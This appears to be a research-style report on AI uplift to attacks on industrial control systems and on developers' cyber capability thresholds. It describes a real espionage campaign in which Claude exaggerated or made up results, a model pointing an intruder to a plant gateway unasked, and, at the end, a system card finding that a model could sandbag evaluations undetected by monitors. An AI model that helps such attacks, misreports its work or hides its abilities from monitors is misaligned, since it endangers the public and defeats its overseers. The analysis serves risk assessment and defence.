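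According to the agencies, the attackers had reached the stage of studying possible targets and testing their scripts against particular PLC models, probably to prepare for disruption later. It is less clear whether they had already changed anything on a victim's controller. The agencies list writing to a controller's memory among the attackers' techniques, but elsewhere describe it as something the attackers were preparing to do. Even if they had made changes, these may not have caused disruption, since PLCBench showed that a value the PLC accepts often has no lasting effect on the process.

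The agencies list damage to equipment and danger to staff as possible results, but they don't report that either has happened. In *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University in Virginia also reads the warning as describing mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

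The agencies have published little evidence for the warning. They name no attacker, victim or AI model, and they don't say how many controllers were affected or how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They may be protecting victims or intelligence sources. Five agencies are unlikely to have issued such a warning without some basis, so the warning is itself evidence that the activity is real, but it is much weaker evidence of the activity's scale. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* describes attacks at "an unprecedented scale" in its headline, but the agencies give no figures to support this.

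The agencies also claim that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop working scripts against industrial systems. They offer no measurement, but CritBench makes the claim plausible. Its agents did much better with ready-made protocol tools, and a script that handles communication with a PLC should help a human attacker in a similar way. Rashid and colleagues found that models sometimes write code for the wrong manufacturer's controller. An attacker who tests each script on the right PLC would quickly discover this error, and the agencies describe this kind of testing.

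Press accounts disagree about who was responsible. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* does not identify the attackers, and TechRadar says their identity is unknown. Infosecurity Magazine says the activity is likely linked to attacks on American water systems by suspected Iranian state-backed hackers. The agencies make no such link in the August warning.

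Some circumstantial evidence supports the link. In April, the FBI and other agencies published a separate advisory on attackers affiliated with Iran, and on 22 July they added Siemens to the list of makers whose controllers those attackers had targeted. But a shared target is weak evidence that the attackers are the same, because several unrelated groups could easily go after the same exposed controllers, especially when anyone can find them through a public catalogue.

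### Attacks in which nobody has established a role for AI

The April advisory concerns attacks that had already disrupted operations. In July, the agencies added advice to it on detecting malicious changes to reusable blocks of code in PLC programs. This suggests that some attackers were changing the control programs themselves, not just setpoints.

A larger wave of attacks became public at the end of July. TechRadar reports that attackers reached the OT of 30 community water systems in Minnesota and that there were signs of Iranian involvement. *وقتی آب و برق هم به میدان جنگ سایبری میآیند*, from the Iranian news site Tabnak, relays a CSIS finding that the attacks had reached at least 12 states. It adds that the group CyberAv3ngers claimed responsibility for some of them, and that nobody had officially attributed all of them to Iran when CSIS published. On 20 August, *What we know so far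 about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still described the Iranian link as a suspicion.

Nobody has publicly established that AI played a part in these attacks. They are easy to confuse with the activity in the August warning, since both involved American PLCs in the same summer. Less than a week after the warning, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) presented a wave of attacks on utilities as an effect of AI. However, the August warning reports AI use but no disruption, and no public evidence connects the activity it describes to the attacks that did cause disruption.

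Attackers did similar things before capable agents existed. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* collects official figures on attacks in 2023 and 2024. A group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised at least 75 controllers of one make in the United States, including at least 34 at water and wastewater facilities. In January 2024, attackers in Muleshoe, Texas, guessed the password to a control screen, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. The float switch on the village tank prevents roughly this kind of accident. Models in 2023 had only basic security skills, so AI probably contributed little to attacks in that period.

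Many American water systems were still easy targets after those attacks. Hammer cites a May 2024 EPA report that more than 70% of the water systems the agency had recently inspected were violating basic federal security requirements. Motives had also changed by 2026. TechRadar attributes a significant increase in attacks on infrastructure to the war between the United States and Iran. The war and weak passwords could explain much of the summer's wave of attacks, even if AI played no part.

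AI may still have made it easier to attack many sites at once. Adapting a script to slightly different controllers in dozens of towns is tedious, and a model could do much of that work. But one group had reached 75 controllers in the earlier campaign, so we can't tell from the number of sites alone whether the attackers of 2026 used a model.

The refrigeration attacks are harder to assess, because they required some knowledge of machinery. In October 2026, Yeni Şafak reported that hackers had manipulated supermarket refrigeration systems in France to spoil food and start fires. No role for AI has become public in these attacks or in the earlier sabotage at the Israeli food producer. A model could have supplied textbook knowledge of refrigeration in either case. The controller would have recorded at most the changed settings, not how the attacker chose them.

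The Monterrey intrusion was still the standard example late in the year. At a press briefing on 20 November, Dragos's chief executive Robert Lee, who wrote the two-stage kill chain with Assante, used the intrusion to explain how AI can lead an attacker from IT to OT, according to HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘*. No better-documented case of AI use against a plant seems to have become public between October and the briefing.

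Lee also said that, until about 2021, infrastructure differed so much between countries and industries that attackers had to build each destructive attack separately. This implies that they can now reuse more of their work. If he is right, models' general knowledge will become more useful to attackers, because attacks will require less knowledge specific to one plant.

### An earlier espionage campaign

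The main precedent for Monterrey was an espionage campaign that did not involve plant equipment. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002, attributes it to the Chinese state and confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

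Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, judging by the volume, speed and pattern of requests. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. The estimate doesn't measure how much the attack depended on Claude. An attacker could have done much of the same work more slowly with ordinary security tools, which Claude itself relied on heavily.

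Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims. This fault could hinder a saboteur more than a spy. A spy can usually check a password by trying it, but checking a claim about a plant may require a reliable sensor or a view of the plant operators' screens.

Anthropic published no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own systems, and Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed the account for this reason. Anthropic could also see only the group's use of Claude, not its use of other tools. The evidence for the Mexican case is better, because Gambit recovered the attacker's own material and a second company examined part of it.

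### How much incidents can prove

The Monterrey logs are good evidence that a commercial model pointed an intruder to an industrial gateway without being asked. They cover a single case, so they can't show how often this happens, nor can they show what the intruder would have done without the model.

How much uplift the model gave depends on the answer to that second question. Without Claude, the attacker might have missed the gateway, found it a week later, or asked somebody who knew the product. The plant would have kept running in all of these cases, since every attempt to get in failed. If an attempt had succeeded, investigators would still have had to guess whether a person with the same access would have managed it alone, because they couldn't observe the same attacker working without AI.

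Incidents that become public are also a biased sample. Gambit could study the Mexican campaign because it recovered material from the attacker's servers, and a more careful attacker might have left nothing to recover. Model developers can monitor their own services, but they can't monitor open-weight models that people run on private computers.

Anthropic ran into the same difficulty when it studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, because the study includes only people it caught. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, and that what matters is how they organise the models' work. But if skilled attackers are better at avoiding detection, the sample could be misleading about how much skill matters. Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful attackers use a model, and the developer catches 60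 of the careless ones and 10 of the careful ones. About 86% of the banned accounts (60 of 70) would then belong to careless attackers, although they make up only half of all the attackers.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. More reports of disrupted misuse could mean more misuse, better detection, or both.

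Investigators may also miss the use of AI. A model's script can look much like a person's, and victims usually can't see the attacker's conversations with the model. Attackers have therefore probably used AI in far more attacks than have been confirmed. But AI didn't necessarily make a difference in all the unconfirmed cases, since an attacker may have used a model only to translate a manual or tidy up some code.

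Many of the sources also have something to sell. Dragos advises plants to monitor their industrial networks, which is what it sells, and promotes its product on the page that offers its Monterrey report. Security Boulevard reports that Gambit announced $61 million in funding about a week before news of the Mexican campaign came out. Anthropic has more mixed incentives, because its reports on misuse are embarrassing but also advertise how capable its models are and how closely it watches them.

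These interests are a reason to be sceptical of the adjectives, but they don't make the findings false. Dragos sells protection, yet it writes that current models provide no new industrial capability and that it has not observed attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. These statements go against its commercial interest, so they deserve more weight than its slogans. The American agencies have no product to sell, but they have published much less that outsiders can check.

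## Which attackers gain and how to estimate the added risk

Incident reports can't show how many attacks succeed only because the attacker had a model. An analyst can still estimate the added risk by splitting it into factors and asking how AI changes each one. For attacks on plants, the formula is:

*R* = *N* × *r* × *e* × *f* × *H*

*R* is the expected harm per year, and *N* is the number of attacks attempted in that year. The next three factors are probabilities: *r* that an attempt reaches the control network, *e* that an attempt that reaches it produces a physical effect, and *f* that the plant's protection and operators then fail to stop it. *H* is the average harm from an attack that succeeds at all three stages.

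American officials have long used a shorter version, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, to set priorities for protecting infrastructure from terrorists. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) considered these three parts a suitable way to break risk down. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) warned that multiplying them can misdirect spending on defences.

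### An example with invented numbers

Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a year on a country's waterworks, and 5% of them, or 10, reach a control network. If 10% of those produce a physical effect, that is one a year. If protection and operators fail to stop half of such effects, the result is 0.5 damaging events a year, or one every two years. These numbers and the changes in the table are all invented.

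| | *N* | *r* | *e* | *f* | Damaging events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| AI makes physical effects more likely | 200 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Attackers also try twice as often | 400 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Utilities then halve their exposure | 400 | 0.025 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.5 |

Utilities could halve their exposure by taking half of the reachable controllers off the internet, whether or not AI affects *r*, because halving any factor halves the total. PLCBench's success rate of 31.3% doesn't translate directly into a value for *e*, because its agents faced small simulated processes on controllers that the researchers had left open.

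If each event costs $2 million on average, the expected harm rises from $1 million to $6 million a year before utilities respond. Rare disasters can add even more expected harm. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion blackout, also an invented figure, would add $10 million a year.

### Why the factors are not independent

Multiplying the chances is correct only if each one is measured among the attempts that passed the previous step. Analysts rarely have such figures, so they tend to multiply averages from different sources, and the result can be badly wrong. Suppose half of the 200 attempts are against weak plants, where the three chances are 0.09, 0.18 and 0.80, and half are against strong plants, where they are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20. The averages are still 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50, but the expected number of damaging events is 1.3 a year, nearly all of them at weak plants, instead of the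 0.5 that multiplying the averages gives. Real plants may differ in this way, because a utility that leaves a default password on a controller probably also has nobody watching the network at night.

If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more people will probably try them, so an increase in *e* can also increase *N*. If utilities disconnect their most exposed controllers, some attackers will give up and others will switch to a different kind of plant, so halving exposure could reduce the risk by either more or less than half.

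### What novices gain

A novice lacks security skills and engineering knowledge, and often doesn't know where to start. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the American research institute RAND ran a randomised trial for the UK's AISI to test how much AI helps with the security skills. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people, half of them using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, attempted three chains of hacking challenges.

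Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with technical skills. Even the 18-point difference could be due to chance, because an even split of 157 people by skill and access to AI would put about 39 in each group, for a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, perhaps by giving them basic skills or the motivation to continue.

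In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND then tried the same challenges with agents. The researchers used Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models act on a user's computer, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents solved all the challenges, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People using the chatbots of August 2025 had eight hours and almost never solved the harder ones. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

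No novices took part in this second study, so RAND inferred what they could do from what its own researchers did with simple prompts, which seems fair for these challenges. Some of the times and costs may be too low, because one model built on progress that another had already made on the target. The challenges also had no active defenders and covered networks, operating systems and software flaws, not industrial equipment. The results therefore suggest that novices will make more attempts and reach more of the networks that are poorly protected, but they provide little evidence about *e*.

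Other data suggest that experts gain more. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day competition run by the training company Hack The Box, with 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams did better with agents, while less-skilled teams did worse. The company doesn't appear to have assigned teams at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analysed 2,299 chat messages and found that many teams under time pressure handed whole tasks to the AI. The results depended strongly on the users' expertise.

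These findings are compatible if expertise stops mattering once an agent can do the whole task alone. By April 2026, agents could do that on RAND's challenges. At a plant, someone still has to judge whether the agent has done what it reports, which is hard for a novice.

### What criminal groups and states gain

Organised criminal groups already have people who can break into networks. They usually lack control engineers and have little reason to hire any, because they earn their money from ransoms. In early 2025, experts consulted for *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) thought that the models of the time might increase such a group's chance of developing and deploying malware by 5 to 10%, from a baseline of 25%. Models have since improved so much that this estimate is mainly of historical interest. Today, models probably help these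 groups most by letting them attack more victims with the same staff.

Ransomware can stop production without anyone tampering with a controller. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counts 57 publicly known attacks with physical consequences in heavy industry and infrastructure in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025* (Peterson, 2026) attributes 23 of the 57 to ransomware, down from 45 the year before. States caused 3, and hacktivists, who attack to promote a cause, caused 11. Ginter and colleagues think that most of the remaining 20 were also ransomware. Ginter's employer sells protection for industrial networks, but the report lists every incident, so others can check the count.

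A state with a serious cyber programme can already hire engineers, buy the equipment to test an attack, and wait for years, so AI would mainly save its specialists time and let them prepare attacks on more plants. Ginter and colleagues argue that states use the cheapest tools that will do the job, because defenders learn to stop an expensive tool once they have seen it. If so, states can do more than their past attacks show, and some of what AI adds to their abilities would stay hidden until a war.

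In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected that only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. It also called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. The second forecast already looks doubtful, because AISI's agents have taken over a hardened simulated network by themselves, though nobody was defending it.

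Hacktivists may be the attackers whose risk to plants increases most. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* (January 2024) grouped them with opportunistic criminals as novices. Hacktivists want visible damage, which most criminals don't, but they have few engineers compared with states. A model therefore offers them engineering knowledge they lack, while a ransomware group may have no use for it.

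### Where AI lowers the cost of an attack

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger is AI greatly reducing the time, money or skill needed for attack stages that used to require a lot. Finding an unknown flaw, for example, can take experts months.

"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to select seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of previously unknown flaws. It uses incident data and expert interviews to identify which stages of each kind are hardest for attackers. It then tests models on those stages to try to measure how much time or skill a model saves, and combine the savings into one score.

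Suppose an attack on a plant takes 100 working days, with 30 spent on the intrusion and 70 on studying the process and testing the attack. (These figures are invented.) A model that cuts the intrusion time by 90% saves 27 days, while one that halves the time spent on the other work saves 35. A high score on intrusion tasks can therefore matter less than a modest gain in engineering.

Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges in tests by Rodriguez and colleagues. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks about avoiding detection and attribution but only about 6% of those about exploiting flaws. Eighteen months later, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at finding flaws but hardly any better at hiding. The tests differ, but a defender whose plans relied on models staying as weak at exploiting flaws as they were in 2025 would have been unprepared.

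None of the framework's seven kinds of attack is specifically about controlling a physical process, though Stuxnet appears as an example of an attack that used previously unknown flaws. To cover a plant such as a waterworks, the researchers would need to add the second stage of Assante and Lee's kill chain and measure the resources it requires.

### Published models of the added risk

The most detailed attempt to quantify these risks is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. It models nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Two of the nine models cover capable, well-resourced attackers who move from IT to OT, one at small facilities and one at large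 ones.

The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each of up to 14 steps. For each step, estimators give a range for the chance of success, assuming that the previous step succeeded and that the attacker's AI can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. These conditions reduce the error from combining unrelated averages. A simulation draws thousands of values from the estimators' ranges to produce a range for the total.

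In seven of the nine models, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. No single factor dominated across the models. Because the factors multiply, Murray and colleagues use logarithms to calculate each factor's share of an increase. In the invented example above, AI triples *e* and attackers double *N*, so the total rises sixfold and *e* accounts for log 3/log 6, or 61%, of the increase. In their own models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The reasons given included the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

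In the infrastructure models, better AI drew more attackers towards large facilities, but successful attacks increased more at small ones. This is plausible because small facilities tend to be easier to attack.

Language models made most of these estimates, however. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one risk model, on ransomware at small companies. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Where they could compare the two, Claude's estimates of probabilities were close to the humans', but some of its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. Claude also gave narrower ranges than the original data had, which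 may partly explain why AI reduced the risk in two of the risk models.

For plants, it matters more that Murray and colleagues left out amateur attacks on infrastructure as unrealistic, even though attackers have caused disruption through controllers that were open to the internet with a factory password. The method would work poorly for amateurs anyway, because it multiplies a starting value by the uplift. If no amateurs attack plants today, that value is zero and so is the result, whatever the uplift. The risk models also leave out any response by defenders, and the benchmarks they use don't test industrial skills. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which is good advice, particularly now that AI models are well beyond their October 2025 level.

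### Why damage might stay rare

A sceptic can accept everything so far about models' skills and still expect few damaged plants, because several of the factors depend on things AI doesn't obviously change. *N* depends on motive. Most criminals want money, and a state that blacks out a rival's cities risks retaliation and loses the access it used. Hammer cites a February 2024 US warning that Chinese state attackers had been inside US infrastructure networks for at least five years, preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. If the warning is right, the attackers were willing to wait. He also notes that no cyberattack has blacked out the American grid.

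Manual operation keeps *f* low, because a better model doesn't help an attacker much once a computer no longer controls the valves. When attackers took over the controller of a water station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, the operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand.

Differences between plants limit *e*. An attacker who works out the wiring and limits of one plant has to start again at the next, so even a successful attack should be hard to repeat at scale.

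### How AI could make damage more common

An agent can learn about a particular plant after it gets in, by reading thousands of stolen drawings and manuals in an afternoon and by exploring the equipment. Help Net Security reports that in Booz Allen's laboratory, where the models had no engineering documents, one model recognised a protective relay from its network traffic and identified it as critical to safety. Another found a single gateway with open connections to 14 industrial devices. These details were specific to the site and couldn't have come from a textbook. But a laboratory is tidier than a plant with 30 years of undocumented repairs, where an agent may be unable to tell from the network what a wire does.

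Plants may also differ less than the sceptics assume. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* describes the October 2026 attacks on refrigeration in France, which reached hundreds of supermarkets in one night through internet-connected controllers. Temperatures in some units reached 50°C. AI had no known role, so the case shows only that standard equipment can make an attack repeatable. Supermarket refrigerators are far more alike than refineries, so the argument from local differences remains much stronger for refineries.

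AI could raise *N* by making attempts easy enough for people who would never have spent months on one. Security experts in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) argue similarly that the expertise and effort needed to attack OT used to discourage attackers, and that AI reduces both. Some of these experts work for companies that sell security services. Murray and colleagues' finding about attempts per attacker is a weak objection, since it came from Claude's estimates and doesn't cover people who don't attack plants yet.

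Deterrence works best against a state that others can identify and punish. It works less well against hacktivists, and RAND warns that agents building on earlier intrusions could make it harder to tell who was responsible. Manual operation also has limits. When an attack disabled Russia's system for tracking animal products in 2025, some meat plants switched to printed certificates, but Ginter and colleagues report that others were too automated to do so and stopped processing. Hammer points out that remote connections let a crew of two run a plant that used to need six, but two people can't turn valves by hand at six sites at once.

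The sceptical case therefore seems strongest for large plants and for states at peace. It is weakest for small utilities with standard equipment, especially when the attacker wants publicity and doesn't fear retaliation.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Counts of damaging attacks will be slow to show whether AI has raised the risk. If the true rate is 0.5 a year, two or more attacks will happen in about 9% of years. If AI triples the rate to 1.5, that share rises only to 44%, so people could easily miss the change for some time. Peterson similarly considers the real figures too small for percentages to be useful. Attacks by states and hacktivists together rose from 7 in 2024 to 14 in 2025, but an increase at least that large would happen about one time in ten even if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

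The 2026 attacks on American water systems are harder to explain as chance. Help Net Security reports that the attacks caused flooding and loss of pressure, and that attackers shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI.

The way attacks fail would be more informative than the number of attacks. The sceptics would look right if investigators kept finding that attackers had used AI to break into office networks but got no further than the Monterrey attackers did, or if damage stayed confined to simple equipment with open connections. Their case would weaken if attackers with no industrial background damaged several dissimilar plants within weeks of getting in, particularly if investigators recovered logs of a model working out each plant's wiring and limits from that plant's files. A rise in failed attempts on unusual equipment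 would be earlier evidence against the sceptics, because it would suggest that AI was drawing in new attackers who had not yet learned to succeed.

An experiment could separate the effect of AI from the effects of war or weak passwords. Researchers could have novices and experienced intruders attack the same test plant while operators defend it, and give AI agents to a random half of each group. If the agents helped people break in but hardly changed how often they caused lasting damage, the argument from engineering knowledge would still hold. RAND already recommends tests with active defenders, though it warns that they are much more complex and expensive to build.

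## Capability thresholds in company frameworks and law

Developers have to decide how to release a model long before anyone runs an experiment like that. Several of the largest use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because OpenAI has since declared that a model reached the highest level in cybersecurity.

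### From a harmful ability to a safeguard

OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if the company can measure it and describe how it would lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be immediate or irreversible, and it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.

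OpenAI defines two capability levels for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is Critical if it can, without human help, develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

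No test measures either ability directly, so OpenAI uses stand-ins such as hacking challenges. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on its legal duties, explains that failing some tests can show that a model hasn't reached a level, but passing them doesn't prove that it has. Suppose every model at High would solve at least 60% of a set of challenges. A model that solves 30% is then below High, but one that solves 80% may be at High or may be good at challenges and poor at real operations.

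When tests can't rule out that a model has reached a capability level, OpenAI uses evidence that takes longer to gather, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model and evaluations by outside companies. An internal group of senior staff then recommends a decision, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. Outsiders may advise but don't vote, and a board committee oversees the process.

OpenAI must protect a model rated High against theft, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. For a Critical model, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It is unclear how good the safeguards must be. Those for a High model must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a test that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls "super vague".

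### How large a harm counts

Most attacks on plants would fall far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. GovAI estimated that a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would cause $100 billion in damage. The economic damage alone would fall short of the "hundreds of billions" of dollars in OpenAI's definition, though the blackout might well kill thousands. Wrecking a refinery or contaminating a town's water supply would do even less harm. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also cover lesser harms, but it set its capability levels with the largest harms in mind.

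The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold for harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. If costs scaled evenly with GovAI's estimate, $1 billion would correspond to a million people without power for a week. Yet OpenAI looks for nearly the same abilities in both documents. The top cyber tier in the newer one repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, although the harm it is meant to prevent can be at least 200 times smaller. A model could presumably help cause a billion-dollar incident well before it could break into many hardened systems unaided.

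The thresholds mention infrastructure mostly in passing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives industrial systems as one example of what someone might hack with a model that reaches its Critical threshold. The definition of that threshold refers to "critical systems", which could mean the controllers of a power station or a browser that a billion people use. In December 2025, OpenAI explained its High threshold more broadly. That explanation covers help with an attack like Stuxnet, because it includes meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites "aimed at real-world effects".

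Other developers set different thresholds and revise them often. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had a level for models that enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. The September 2025 version instead defined the level by how much a model adds to the expected harm from high-impact cyberattacks, without tying it to amateurs. The older wording is easier to relate to a waterworks with an exposed controller. The newer wording is closer to the definition of uplift, but it requires estimating the added harm, and published estimates have been very uncertain.

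Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 listed three cyber outcomes to prevent, none of which was physical damage: the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, the automated discovery and exploitation of zero-days in popular software, and large-scale fraud. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set no formal threshold for cyber operations. The company committed to keep investigating them, including destructive attacks, but its binding thresholds concerned AI research and weapons such as biological ones.

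### From High to Critical in seven months

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. After this rise, OpenAI started planning as if each new model might reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in this area.

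On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical capability level. It gave almost no detail, citing only several days of internal tests and the views of experts. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and started monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

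OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes what this involved. If the monitoring raises a highest-priority alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing the monitored work requires. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. However, it paused partly because of the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part, so not all of the delay can be attributed to the threshold.

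OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the 1 September announcement that declared the model Critical, gives more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a widely used browser engine, that had become public between June and August. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while using less computing power, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

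Experts also directed Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it combined new flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when somebody opened a web file. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary user's account and gained full control. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts these attacks took.

This is strong evidence of skill, but it doesn't quite match the definition, because one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. It is also unclear how much the experts contributed. OpenAI paraphrases the threshold as finding and exploiting flaws "across many well-protected systems", which omits the word "critical". Irregular found that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true if "fully hardened" is a higher standard than "hardened", but neither company defines its term. AISI's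 later result on Zero Energy fits the other half of the definition better, since the model was given a general goal and broke into a defended network.

OpenAI was probably right to declare Critical before every part of the definition was met, because waiting would have meant running the model under weaker rules. But we can infer little about industrial plants from the declaration, because none of the evidence in *Path to Astra* concerns an industrial system.

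The declaration did not stop development either. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical on 1 September, and released it on 3 September with its most advanced cyber functions restricted. OpenAI held that its new safeguards already reduced the risk enough. This is consistent with the framework, because the promise to halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which leaves OpenAI to decide when its own obligation ends.

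### Decisions since October

On 5 November, OpenAI rated a second model Critical: GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. Mehraj reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High. OpenAI says the new model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers and many industrial devices. This is much closer to "many" than the evidence for Astra was, although all the flaws are in one piece of software.

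International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that outsiders have verified little of this so far. The best-supported result is for the Firefox browser. Its developer, Mozilla, classified 81 of the new flaws as high severity and has released fixes for many of them.

GPT-6 Cyber and Astra are both rated Critical, the highest level, so the scale does not distinguish between their capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including tasks that Astra did not refuse.

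Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. OpenAI now writes safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. A single rating for the whole model would be a poor guide to such decisions, since the two Astra models may well be equally capable of carrying out attacks but differ in how reliably they behave.

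In August, OpenAI promised to revise its *Preparedness Framework* to cover training as well as release. Its September declaration still used the April 2025 definitions.

### When a test can no longer rule anything out

These tests can show that a model is below the threshold only if the model fails them. Once every new model passes, the developer has to rely on judgement or build a harder test. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* reports that benchmarks for finding and exploiting flaws are starting to saturate, meaning that scores are near the maximum. In its own results, for example, Astra averaged 100% on short tasks, both for attacks on simulated networks and for finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94% and 85% respectively.

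A low score is also informative only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI designed these tests to push the model into evading detection, so they show that monitoring its reasoning would not reliably expose deliberate underperformance, but not that it hides its abilities unprompted. High scores don't have this problem, because a model can't easily fake a working exploit.

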